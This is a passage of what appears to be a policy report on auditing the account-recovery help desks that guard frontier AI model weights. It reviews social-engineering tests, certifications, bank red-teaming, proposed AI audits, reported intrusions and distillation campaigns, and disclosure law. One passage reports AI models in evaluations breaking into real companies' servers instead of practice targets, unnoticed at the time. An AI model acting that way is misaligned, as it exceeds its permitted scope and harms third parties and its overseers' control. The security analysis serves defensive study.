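US government auditors have published more precise figures, but for calls in the other direction, in which they posed as technical support and phoned employees. The longest series comes from the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA* (2007) reports the first and last results. The accounting firm KPMG ran a similar test at the Department of Homeland Security for the department's inspector general. Nextgov's *Audit* (2016) describes that test, and CIO Dive gives its result.

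| Test | What the callers tried to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IRS, 2001 | Persuade employees to change their password to one the caller suggested | 71% complied |
| IRS, 2004 | The same, with 100 employees | 35% complied |
| IRS, 2007 | The same, with 102 employees | 60% complied |
| Homeland Security, reported in 2016 | Obtain login details from 28 employees and contractors | Reached eight, none of whom complied |
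| IBM clients, undated | Persuade help desks to reset an employee's password | Every test succeeded, number unpublished |

The tax agency's results show that a good score can quickly go out of date. The share of employees who did what the test caller asked halved between 2001 and 2004, then rose again by far more than chance would explain if the samples were comparable. In 2007, only eight of the 102 employees contacted the inspector general's office or the agency's security staff to check that the caller was genuine, according to CBS News' *Official*. The inspector general found this especially disturbing because the agency had taken many steps to raise awareness.

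The Homeland Security result looks much better, but eight refusals are compatible with a true compliance rate as high as 37%. Neither series measures how a help desk treats an employee who has lost a key. Help-desk agents handle such requests every day and have a procedure to follow, while most employees seldom get a call from technical support.

### What certificates cover

Many technology companies offer customers a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate as evidence of good security. For SOC 2, an accounting firm assesses the company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and certification bodies check the company's system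 every year.

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 both cover enrolment and recovery to some extent. The SOC 2 criteria expect a company to register and authorise users before issuing their credentials. The guidance accompanying ISO 27001 advises companies to verify a user's identity before replacing a password or other login secret. An assessor typically reads the reset procedure, interviews staff, and inspects a sample of past requests.

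This inspection can find problems that outside callers cannot, such as hundreds of resets with no record of an identity check. But if an impostor passed a weak check, the record may look the same as an honest employee's. The assessor has evidence that the agent followed the procedure, but nobody has tried to defeat it. The company also largely decides which systems the assessment covers, so a certificate for its public service may not cover the systems where researchers handle weights.

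### How regulators test banks

Banks undergo a more demanding kind of test, also with their consent. Since 2014, British financial regulators have used a programme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* describes it as a targeted assessment of a firm's resistance to cyberattack. Specialists first study who might plausibly attack the firm and how. Another team then imitates those attacks on the firm's live systems, and only a small group inside the firm knows about the test. TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank published in 2018, applies much the same method in the European Union.

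In these tests, a help-desk reset is one step towards something valuable. The testers can find out whether an agent will grant the reset and then what they can reach with the account, which is what an AI developer would most want to know. An outside auditor who stops once the agent agrees can answer only the first question.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises 13 such assessments. Testers exploited weaknesses including help desks with "limited or no authentication of users". This is evidence that a consented test can find the problem. It is also good evidence that close supervision does not fix the problem by itself, because the firms included banks, insurers and market operators that regulators already supervise closely.

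The summary leaves out how many of the 13 firms had this weakness and how many calls succeeded. It gives a total of 469 successful tactics across all the tests, or about 36 per firm, but this total covers every stage of the simulated attacks. Pooling the results protects individual firms but makes it impossible to calculate how often the help-desk calls succeeded. It would protect frontier AI developers less well, because there are so few that an attacker who read that "some" had a weak help desk could try them all.

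### What RAND asks for

RAND's benchmarks include outside testing from SL2 upwards. At SL1, the company's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year. At SL2, an accredited outside organisation must review the system and try to break into it before the company considers it secure. The security team also runs drills on employees, including fake phishing messages.

SL3 requires much more. The company's own team tests the system continuously, and the company also hires an elite, well-funded outside team with a record of finding and exploiting serious flaws. The outside team sees the system's design and code, receives employee credentials to test what an insider could do, and can generally get any other access it needs to test more of the system. RAND wants it to pay special attention to the interface to the weights and "its authentication system".

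Staff credentials save the testers time, but a team that starts with a valid login doesn't need to deceive the help desk. It could document thoroughly what a stolen identity can reach without finding out how easily someone could steal one. Account recovery is plausibly part of the authentication system, and the testers may ask to include it, but a company that wanted to be sure would name recovery and key replacement in the contract.

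RAND also wants testers to examine each independent layer of security separately and to treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. A developer that counts its login system as a layer could not excuse a mistaken reset by arguing that an output limit would have stopped the thief. At SL4, the company also tries to extract its own weights, by hand and with automated tools. RAND offers this as guidance for security teams and says that its benchmarks are not a compliance regime.

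### The 2026 proposal for auditing AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine each frontier developer as a whole, with deep access to confidential information. They list the theft of model weights under information security, one of their four areas of risk. They warn that an audit of a company's public service could give a misleadingly good result if the company protects that service well but leaves its stored weights exposed.

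They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which are unrelated to NIST's authentication assurance levels despite the shared abbreviation. At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one AI system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 takes months and includes staff interviews, internal records and checks on whether employees follow the written policies. Level 3 lasts several years and gives auditors authority to examine any system or process. Level 4 adds unannounced inspections and aims to detect deliberate deception.

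A weak help desk could easily escape notice at level 1. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch gaps between policy and practice and failures of basic security controls only from level 2, and then only in the areas the auditors sample. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

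They respond in detail to the worry that auditors would become a security risk. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on devices that it monitors, and only some of the team would see the most sensitive material. Boards and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The test environment should also prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests. A help-desk test needs similar protection, because a manager who knows the date can put the best agents on the phones.

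According to Brundage and colleagues, auditing as they define it did not yet exist as of December 2025. One of the closest examples was when METR, an AI evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit of staff account recovery at an AI developer, with or without the developer's consent. Developers may well have commissioned such tests and kept the results private, as most companies do.

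| Kind of test | What it can examine in recovery | Who chooses the scope | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | Written procedures and records of past resets | Mostly the company | A certificate, or the fact that a report exists |
| Penetration test with social engineering | Whether agents accept an impostor | The company | Nothing |
| CBEST or TIBER-EU | Whether agents accept an impostor, and where the account leads | The firm, with its regulators | Pooled findings, if any |
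| RAND's SL3 outside team | Login to the weight interface, and what staff credentials can reach | The company, though testers can ask for more | RAND requires no publication |
| Level 2 audit proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Whether staff follow the policy, in sampled areas | The auditor, within agreed terms | A summary or redacted report |

### Whether a company would look hard enough

Narayanan and Lee doubt that such tests are enough. Commissioned auditors usually check against established criteria, so they can miss a kind of flaw that nobody has written down. A company also has little reason to look for flaws that mainly hurt other people.

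The point about criteria applies well to certificates but poorly to simulated attacks. The CBEST testers found weak help desks by imitating attackers, and IBM's team got past a code word that would have satisfied most checklists. A test done with the company's consent does not have to be routine, although the company can still narrow the scope until testers can find nothing embarrassing.

The argument about incentives is weaker for model weights, because a theft would hurt the developer as well as others. But RAND warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company.

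Suppose a thorough test, and the repairs that follow, reduce the yearly chance of theft by *d*. If a theft would cost the developer *C* and everyone else *E*, the test is worth *d* × *C* a year to the developer and *d* × (*C* + *E*) to society. Let *C* be $200 million, roughly the reported cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra, and let *E* be $2 billion, an invented figure. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 2 audit might cost $1 million or more.

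| Reduction in the yearly chance of theft | Worth to the developer | Worth to everyone, developer included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $2 million | $22 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | $200,000 | $2.2 million |

If the audit costs $1 million and its benefit lasts a year, the developer would pay for it in the first case and refuse in the second, although society would gain from both. Self-interest should therefore lead a developer to look for a glaring weakness in its help desk, but not necessarily for a subtle one. Testing only the help desk would presumably cost far less than a full audit, which narrows the gap between the developer's interest and society's. However, the developer has to guess the size of the reduction before any testing, and a company that has just given every employee a security key is likely to guess low.

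Narayanan and Lee's objection is therefore a good reason not to let the company control every part of the test, but it does not give outsiders a safe way to run one without permission. A company can consent to a test without choosing the tester, setting the scope or deciding what the public learns. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop developers from seeking out a lenient auditor, and at level 3 they want someone other than the audited company to pay. They cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients for most of their income. Auditors of frontier AI would have even fewer clients to choose from.

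## How close a single stolen identity has brought intruders to frontier models

If model weights have much stronger controls than the rest of a company's IT, intruders at AI companies should get into ordinary systems fairly often but fail to reach the weights. If the weights share the weaknesses of those systems, some intruders should get further. The published cases mostly fit the first prediction, although the evidence that intruders didn't reach the weights comes largely from the companies themselves. No published account of these cases mentions a help-desk reset.

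### Messages and personnel records

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that someone had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The intruder copied details about the design of the company's technology from a staff forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed he was a private individual without links to a foreign government. The newspaper did not explain how he got in. He could have used a stolen password, a software flaw or a help-desk reset, so the case is not evidence for or against the importance of account recovery.

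A better-documented case became public on 26 October 2026. Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours through flaws in third-party business software. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed the company's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got into a limited set of sales, human-resources and IT systems, but said the start-up had not reached source code or weights.

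Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the outside tools. This somewhat supports the view that a developer guards certain systems much better than others, though Anthropic has the most interest in saying so. The stronger defences did not protect the salary details and Slack messages, which Cathedral reached another way.

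凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, gives a fuller account. Cathedral's researchers also accessed some business contacts of customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

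Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, a form of standing consent, but the two companies still disagreed about its conduct. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the programme's rules and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the minimum. The published accounts describe software flaws and no deception of staff, so the episode doesn't show how Anthropic's help desk treats callers. It is still relevant to account recovery, because any company that verifies callers by asking about their employment should assume, after a breach of its personnel records, that strangers know the answers.

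### A contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected testers because of its hacking ability. The group's members collect information about unreleased models and communicate on a private Discord channel. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they got access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity work. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased models. The Next Web reports that the group supported its claims with screenshots and a live demonstration.

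Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems. No findings from the investigation seem to have become public by December 2026.

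If Bloomberg's account is right, the contractor had genuine access and shared it with people who had no right to it, so this was probably not a stolen identity. Perfect identity checks at a help desk would only have confirmed the contractor's identity. An audit of account recovery would have missed the problem, although an audit of the rules on which suppliers' staff can reach an unreleased model might have found it.

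However, an impostor who persuaded a help desk to reset the same contractor's login might well have gained the same access. The case is therefore useful evidence that, in April 2026, one outside worker's identity could give an intruder the use of a model unavailable to the public. People who think AI companies have the same weakness as other companies would have expected the intrusion to start at a supplier, as it did for some victims of Lapsus$.

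The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, up to three weeks after first gaining it. Anthropic's statement referred to a report of the access, which suggests but does not establish that the company learned of the problem from outside.

### Using a model and holding its weights

The group's members used Mythos Preview by sending requests to somebody else's machines, and nobody has reported that they obtained its weights. Anthropic could cut off this access and study any logs that it or the vendor had kept. If the members had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from running the model or seen logs of how they used it.

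An intruder can still do serious harm by using a model without stealing its weights. In November 2025, as Chowdhary notes, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations. For someone who needs a dangerous model for only a few weeks, a stolen login may be nearly as useful as the weights. A developer that measured its security only by whether the weights were stolen would overlook this risk.

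The best-known leaks of model weights are the two that RAND counted in 2024. Meta had sent its language model to researchers who applied for it, and somebody soon posted the files online. Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access. Both developers had already given the files to people outside the company, so the leakers didn't have to get past an interface or output limit, or impersonate anyone. The leaks are good evidence for keeping the number of copies small, but they don't show how secure weights are when a developer keeps every copy behind strict controls.

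None of the incidents at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic is a confirmed theft of weights, but this does not show that nobody has stolen any.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also get some of a model's value without access to its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is common and legitimate, but a developer can also use it on a rival's model without permission.

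On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The alleged abuse included coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts, the use of proxy networks and attempts to bypass the providers' controls, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. TechRadar notes that the Chinese embassy in Washington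 had denied earlier accusations of this kind.

The quantities involved are modest. A token is about four characters of English text, so ten billion tokens, an illustrative figure, come to about 40 GB, or 4% of the size of a 1 TB weights file. At an invented price of five cents per thousand tokens, they would cost

10,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.05 = $500,000,

which is half the budget that RAND allows a crime syndicate for a single operation. A limit on outgoing data is an awkward defence here, because the answers are the product that the company sells.

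A competitor that can buy a model's answers and train its own model on them has less reason to deceive a help desk to steal the weights. But a model trained this way is usually less capable than the original, so a thief who wants the original's full capabilities still needs the weights.

Distillers resemble Narayanan and Lee's UI-bound adversary because they send requests through an interface ordinary customers use. A policy audit might therefore reveal more about how distillers get accounts than about the help desk that replaces employees' keys.

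| What an outsider obtains | What the company achieves by cutting off access | Published cases |
|---|---|---|
| Internal messages and documents | It stops further reading, but any copies remain | OpenAI, 2023; Cathedral's test of Anthropic, 2026 |
| Use of a model | It ends the use | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
| A large collection of a model's answers | It stops the collection growing, but models already trained on it remain | Alleged distillation campaigns since late 2024 |
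| The weights | Nothing | Meta, 2023; Mistral, 2024 |

### Employees need no reset

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took confidential material using the access his job gave him. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another. The department's list of stolen secrets does not include model weights.

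In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, and the department announced the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdicts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Chhabria said the evidence "merely suggested" a late intention to make money from that government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

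Chhabria upheld the trade-secret verdicts. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By October, Ding was appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). That month the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

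An impostor with the engineer Ding's login could presumably have taken the same pages, and in far less than the 11 months he took. Even at a generous 1 MB each, two thousand pages come to 2 GB, or one five-hundredth of a 1 TB weights file. The case is good evidence that a single identity can expose a developer's know-how, but it doesn't show whether the same account could have reached any weights.

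A second insider case is still an allegation. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room to capture conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He had joined the company in 2025, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). If the charge is true, he used a microphone to seek information that his staff login did not give him, so better account recovery would not have stopped him.

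These other routes limit what a company can gain from a better help desk. Suppose that in a given year the chance of a serious loss is 2% through a mistaken reset, 4% through an insider and 4% through a supplier. The figures are invented, and the calculation treats the three as independent. The chance of at least one loss is

1 − 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 9.7%.

A help desk that never made a mistake would lower this by about a fifth, to 7.8%. That may still be worth the effort, because a company can rewrite its reset rules in a few weeks but can't be sure of the intentions of everyone it employs.

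### Intrusions that stay out of the record

The absence of known resets is only weak evidence that resets are rare. The route is at least roughly known in six of the cases: the two leaks of weights, Ding, the conference room, Mythos Preview and Cathedral. None of the six is reported to have involved a reset. Even if they were a random sample of all serious security failures at AI developers, the method used to calculate the phone carriers' intervals would allow resets to account for up to 46% of those failures.

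These cases are not a random sample. Prosecutors publicise the insiders they catch, Cathedral sells security tools, and the Mythos group demonstrated its access to a journalist. A criminal who had fooled a help desk would have little reason to announce it, and the company might also prefer to keep quiet. OpenAI's staff knew about the 2023 intrusion for more than a year before the public did.

Companies can also fail to notice intrusions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check the records of its own tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic found three occasions on which models that were supposed to attack practice software had instead got into real companies' systems. It had not noticed at the time. Fortune (2026) reports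 that two of the three companies confirmed they had not noticed either, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

A frontier developer presumably watches its weights more closely than those companies watched their systems. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. It is unclear from that statement how much the monitoring missed.

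Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer detects half of all weight thefts and that half of the detected ones become public. Each theft then has a one-in-four chance of becoming public, and the chance that none of three independent thefts does is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic has said that the Mythos group stayed inside the vendor's environment and that Cathedral never reached the weights. Both assurances depend on how much its monitoring and logs captured, and no outsider appears to have published a check of either.

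## Whether findings would be fixed, published or required by law

An audit improves security only if someone acts on its findings. After the SIM-swap study, the Princeton researchers took their findings to the companies, then to the public and eventually to a regulator. An AI developer has a stronger motive than a website to fix a weak help desk, but some of the obstacles the researchers met had little to do with motive.

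### Reports to 17 websites

In January 2020, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues told 17 websites that a SIM swap alone could open some of their users' accounts (*Vulnerability reporting is dysfunctional*). For each site, they looked first for an email address for security reports, then for a bug-bounty programme, and turned to customer support as a last resort. After 60 days they retested the sites, except those that said they had fixed the flaw.

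Four sites fixed the flaw in response to the team's report. Adobe, Snapchat and eBay acted promptly, but the fourth fixed it only after the team had tried every official channel and sent a direct message to someone at the company on Twitter. Blizzard, Microsoft and TaxAct no longer had the flaw either, but none of them had told the team, so the report may or may not have prompted the change. Nine sites were still vulnerable by default, including the payment services PayPal and Venmo.

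Five sites never replied, and staff at five misunderstood the report. Microsoft, PayPal and Yahoo knew what a SIM swap was but did not see that their own login rules made SIM swaps so damaging. PayPal closed the report as out of scope because the phone carriers "need to fix it on their side". The carriers did need to fix it, but PayPal could have protected its users without waiting for them. An AI developer could make the same mistake about a help desk run by a contractor.

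Reports to the carriers got through more easily but achieved little. Narayanan and Lee say that only one of their five reports to the major carriers led to fixes, and those were partial. Two carriers also began to inform subscribers better about reassigned phone numbers. The carriers seem to have understood the problem but lacked a reason to solve it, whereas staff at several websites did not understand it. A company that bears the loss itself is less likely to leave a known problem unsolved, but no more likely to understand the problem.

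### Channels built for software bugs

Three of the four reports that the team sent through bug-bounty platforms produced no result because they described no software bug. The platform's staff screen each report before the website's security team sees it. They can check a software bug by repeating the steps that trigger it, but they can't check a bad rule about whom to believe that way. Lee and colleagues add that one platform, HackerOne, restricted people who had too many reports closed. A researcher who kept reporting policy flaws could therefore lose the right to report anything.

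All four attempts through customer support failed too. If the flaw were in the help desk, support staff might be reporting on their own department.

Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, replied beneath the article. He said that in Bugcrowd's case, the researchers had probably received an automatic response but had never claimed the ticket it opened, so the conversation ended. He agreed that policy flaws are common and that many defenders overlook them, and suggested that the team propose a new category for Bugcrowd's public list of vulnerability types. His account suggests that one of the failures was partly a mix-up, but it also confirms that the list had no obvious place for this kind of flaw.

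AI developers' programmes are further limited if they include the usual ban on deceiving staff. The ban is sensible, but it rules out the most direct way to find out whether staff follow the rules. A company could keep the ban and still accept reports from people who already know of a weakness, such as a former contractor who knows that agents skip the identity check, or an employee who found it suspiciously easy to replace a lost key. No frontier developer appears to advertise a channel specifically for such reports. Creating one would be cheap, but the reports would need to reach somebody with authority over the help desk.

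### The SIM-swap rules

The team had more success, at least on paper, with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which proposed rules against SIM swaps in September 2021 and cited the Princeton study as a reason. The proposal (Federal Register, 2021) would have barred carriers from moving a number to a new SIM without securely authenticating the customer. It would also have required carriers to have a procedure for failed authentication attempts and to tell customers immediately about any SIM change request.

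The team sent the FCC detailed recommendations that November. The FCC adopted its rules two years later, in November 2023, and cited the research more than 50 times, according to Lee and colleagues. The final rules also require staff training, record-keeping and an option for customers to lock their accounts. They cover both prepaid and postpaid service, according to the law firm HWG (2023). Several of these provisions address faults found in the fifty phone calls.

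The FCC also ruled that some kinds of evidence, including call records and recent payments, are too weak to identify a customer. It declined to prescribe approved methods, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). A ban on weak checks removes the easy alternatives that had made the carriers' PINs ineffective, and lets companies adopt better methods without waiting for a new rule.

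The rules nominally took effect on 8 January 2024, but the Federal Register (2023) notice indefinitely delayed many of the main provisions because they involved collecting information and the White House budget office had to review them first. On 5 July 2024, three days before carriers were due to comply with the remaining provisions, the FCC partly granted a request from three industry groups and postponed those too. TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024) says that compliance would begin only after the review ended and the FCC announced a date. It is unclear whether the FCC has announced one since.

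| Date | Step | Time since the study |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | The team releases the SIM-swap study | – |
| September 2021 | The FCC proposes rules | 1 year 8 months |
| November 2023 | The FCC adopts them | 3 years 10 months |
| July 2024 | The FCC postpones all compliance | 4 years 6 months |

T-Mobile nevertheless reported in November 2026 that successful SIM swaps against its customers had fallen by more than 99% since 2022 (Keverenge, 2026, *T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks*). The figure is the company's own and covers only the attacks it knows about. If it is roughly right, a large carrier fixed most of the problem while the legal position was still unsettled. The research may have helped, but so may the prospect of regulation and the cost of losing in court. T-Mobile paid out $33 million after one SIM swap in which a customer lost $38 million in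 cryptocurrency.

T-Mobile also reported a 99% fall in cases where phishing compromised an employee's login. That figure covers logins, not account recovery.

Developers replace their best AI models within about a year, so a rule made on the FCC's timetable of four and a half years would arrive several generations late. A regulator that already had the power to make rules for AI developers could move faster.

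### What California and New York require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to DLA Piper (2025), the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the protection must guard against both internal and external parties.

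The law leaves the choice of security measures to the developer. A company could comply by writing that it uses multi-factor authentication, without saying how an employee who loses a factor regains access. The company must follow what it publishes, so a precise promise about account recovery would expose it to more legal risk than a vague one. This gives its lawyers a reason to keep the text general.

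CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of California's bill would have required a stronger check, an annual independent audit starting in 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety and security protocol, and would have sent the state's Attorney General a high-level summary, exempt from public-records requests. Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill. The Attorney General can still seek civil penalties, but the law does not require anyone outside the company to examine its help desk first.

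New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that the frameworks and transparency reports the act requires are identical to California's. The reports must include how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A reader could therefore learn that outsiders were involved but not whether any of them had tested account recovery.

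Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of New York's act, which required an annual independent audit and a redacted public summary. The March amendment may have removed this requirement, because it brought the act closer to California's, which requires no such audit.

The most useful feature of New York's approach for help desks may be its regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules for AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. The department already supervises security at banks and insurers, so it should recognize a weak reset process.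 The new office could, for instance, ban weak identity checks for any employee with access to weights, much as the FCC did for phone customers.

An executive order from President Trump directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks both state laws could be targets. Congress has not passed a comparable law, so if courts struck down the state laws, no federal duty to describe weight security would replace them.

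### A theft that nobody has to report

California and New York both require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but their definition leaves out most thefts of weights. The amended New York text, published by the New York State Senate, counts unauthorised access to the weights, or their removal, only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and California uses the same test. If a criminal got an employee's account reset and copied a frontier model, neither law would require a report on that ground unless the theft led to death or injury.

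An earlier New York version was broader. According to the State Senate's text, it covered theft of the weights or unauthorised access to them whenever the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The change matters because a warning could do little good after the theft, and by the time someone is injured, the thief may have had the model for months.

When a report is required, New York allows 72 hours, according to Davis Polk. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

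Developers can sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to protect their most capable models against attackers including insiders and non-state groups. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it, whether or not anyone is hurt.

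The code is also more specific about logins. It lists multi-factor authentication, regular reviews of who can access the weights, and outside security reviews. The measure it lists against social engineering is email filtering, which does not stop phone calls. The code does not mention account recovery, but a developer could include it, since signatories may use other measures that achieve the same goal.

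| Rule | Does it mention login, recovery or social engineering? | Who enforces it? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC SIM-swap rules | Yes, for phone customers changing SIM cards | The FCC, once compliance begins | The rules, but not each carrier's results |
| California's SB 53 | No, only cybersecurity practices for weights | The Attorney General | The company's framework, with redactions |
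| New York's RAISE Act | No, the same general duty as California's | A new state office and the Attorney General | Much the same as in California |
| EU code of practice | Login and social engineering, but not recovery | The EU's AI Office | Summaries of some documents |

### Publishing a weakness

Narayanan and Lee see publicity as part of the remedy because it lets users choose safer products, journalists embarrass slow companies, and regulators act on the numbers. Their results partly support this, since the FCC started work after the study became public, while private reports had prompted only a few companies to act. The argument for secrecy is that describing a help desk's weaknesses also shows attackers how to exploit them. Both arguments are correct, and which matters more depends on how many attackers already know about the weakness.

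The table below uses invented numbers for a help desk with a serious flaw. It assumes that the chance of a successful attack is the same each month until the company fixes the flaw.

| What the researcher does | Monthly chance of a successful attack | Months until the fix | Chance of an attack succeeding first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 1% | 24 | 21% |
| Tells the company, which acts | 1% | 2 | 2% |
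| Publishes at once, and a few more attackers try | 5% | 2 | 10% |
| Publishes at once, and many more attackers try | 20% | 2 | 36% |

Publishing a flaw immediately is better than keeping it secret if publication shortens the wait for a fix by a larger factor than it raises the monthly risk of an attack. SIM swaps were already common when the Princeton team wrote about them, so publication probably taught criminals little. A flaw at one AI developer's staff help desk might be unknown to almost everyone, so publishing it could raise the risk greatly.

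Telling the company privately is by far the best option if the company acts. If it does nothing, the risk is the same as in the first row, so researchers often set a deadline. The Princeton team released its study in January 2020 without naming the 17 websites, then added their names and responses in March, after a 60-day deadline had passed. Users of the nine sites that were still vulnerable could then change their settings. Naming an AI developer after 60 days would not give the public this kind of protection, so the developer might reasonably doubt that a researcher would do it.

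Existing laws offer several compromises between full publication and secrecy. California lets developers redact their published frameworks to protect cybersecurity, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These arrangements let officials see more than the public does, but the company still supplies the information.

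An outsider who found a weak help desk would have trouble reporting it through official channels. New York lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but according to IRMI, an insurance publisher, the report must include the date of the incident and the reasons it qualifies. A weakness that nobody has yet exploited has no incident date. The outsider could still write to the new office, but it would have no specific duty to treat the letter as an incident report.

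Employees have a better route, because California forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against staff whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer in such a role who knew that the help desk routinely ignored a check promised in the published framework could report it without deceiving anyone or publishing anything. The protection probably doesn't cover a help-desk agent employed by an outside contractor, who may be the first to know that staff are skipping the check.
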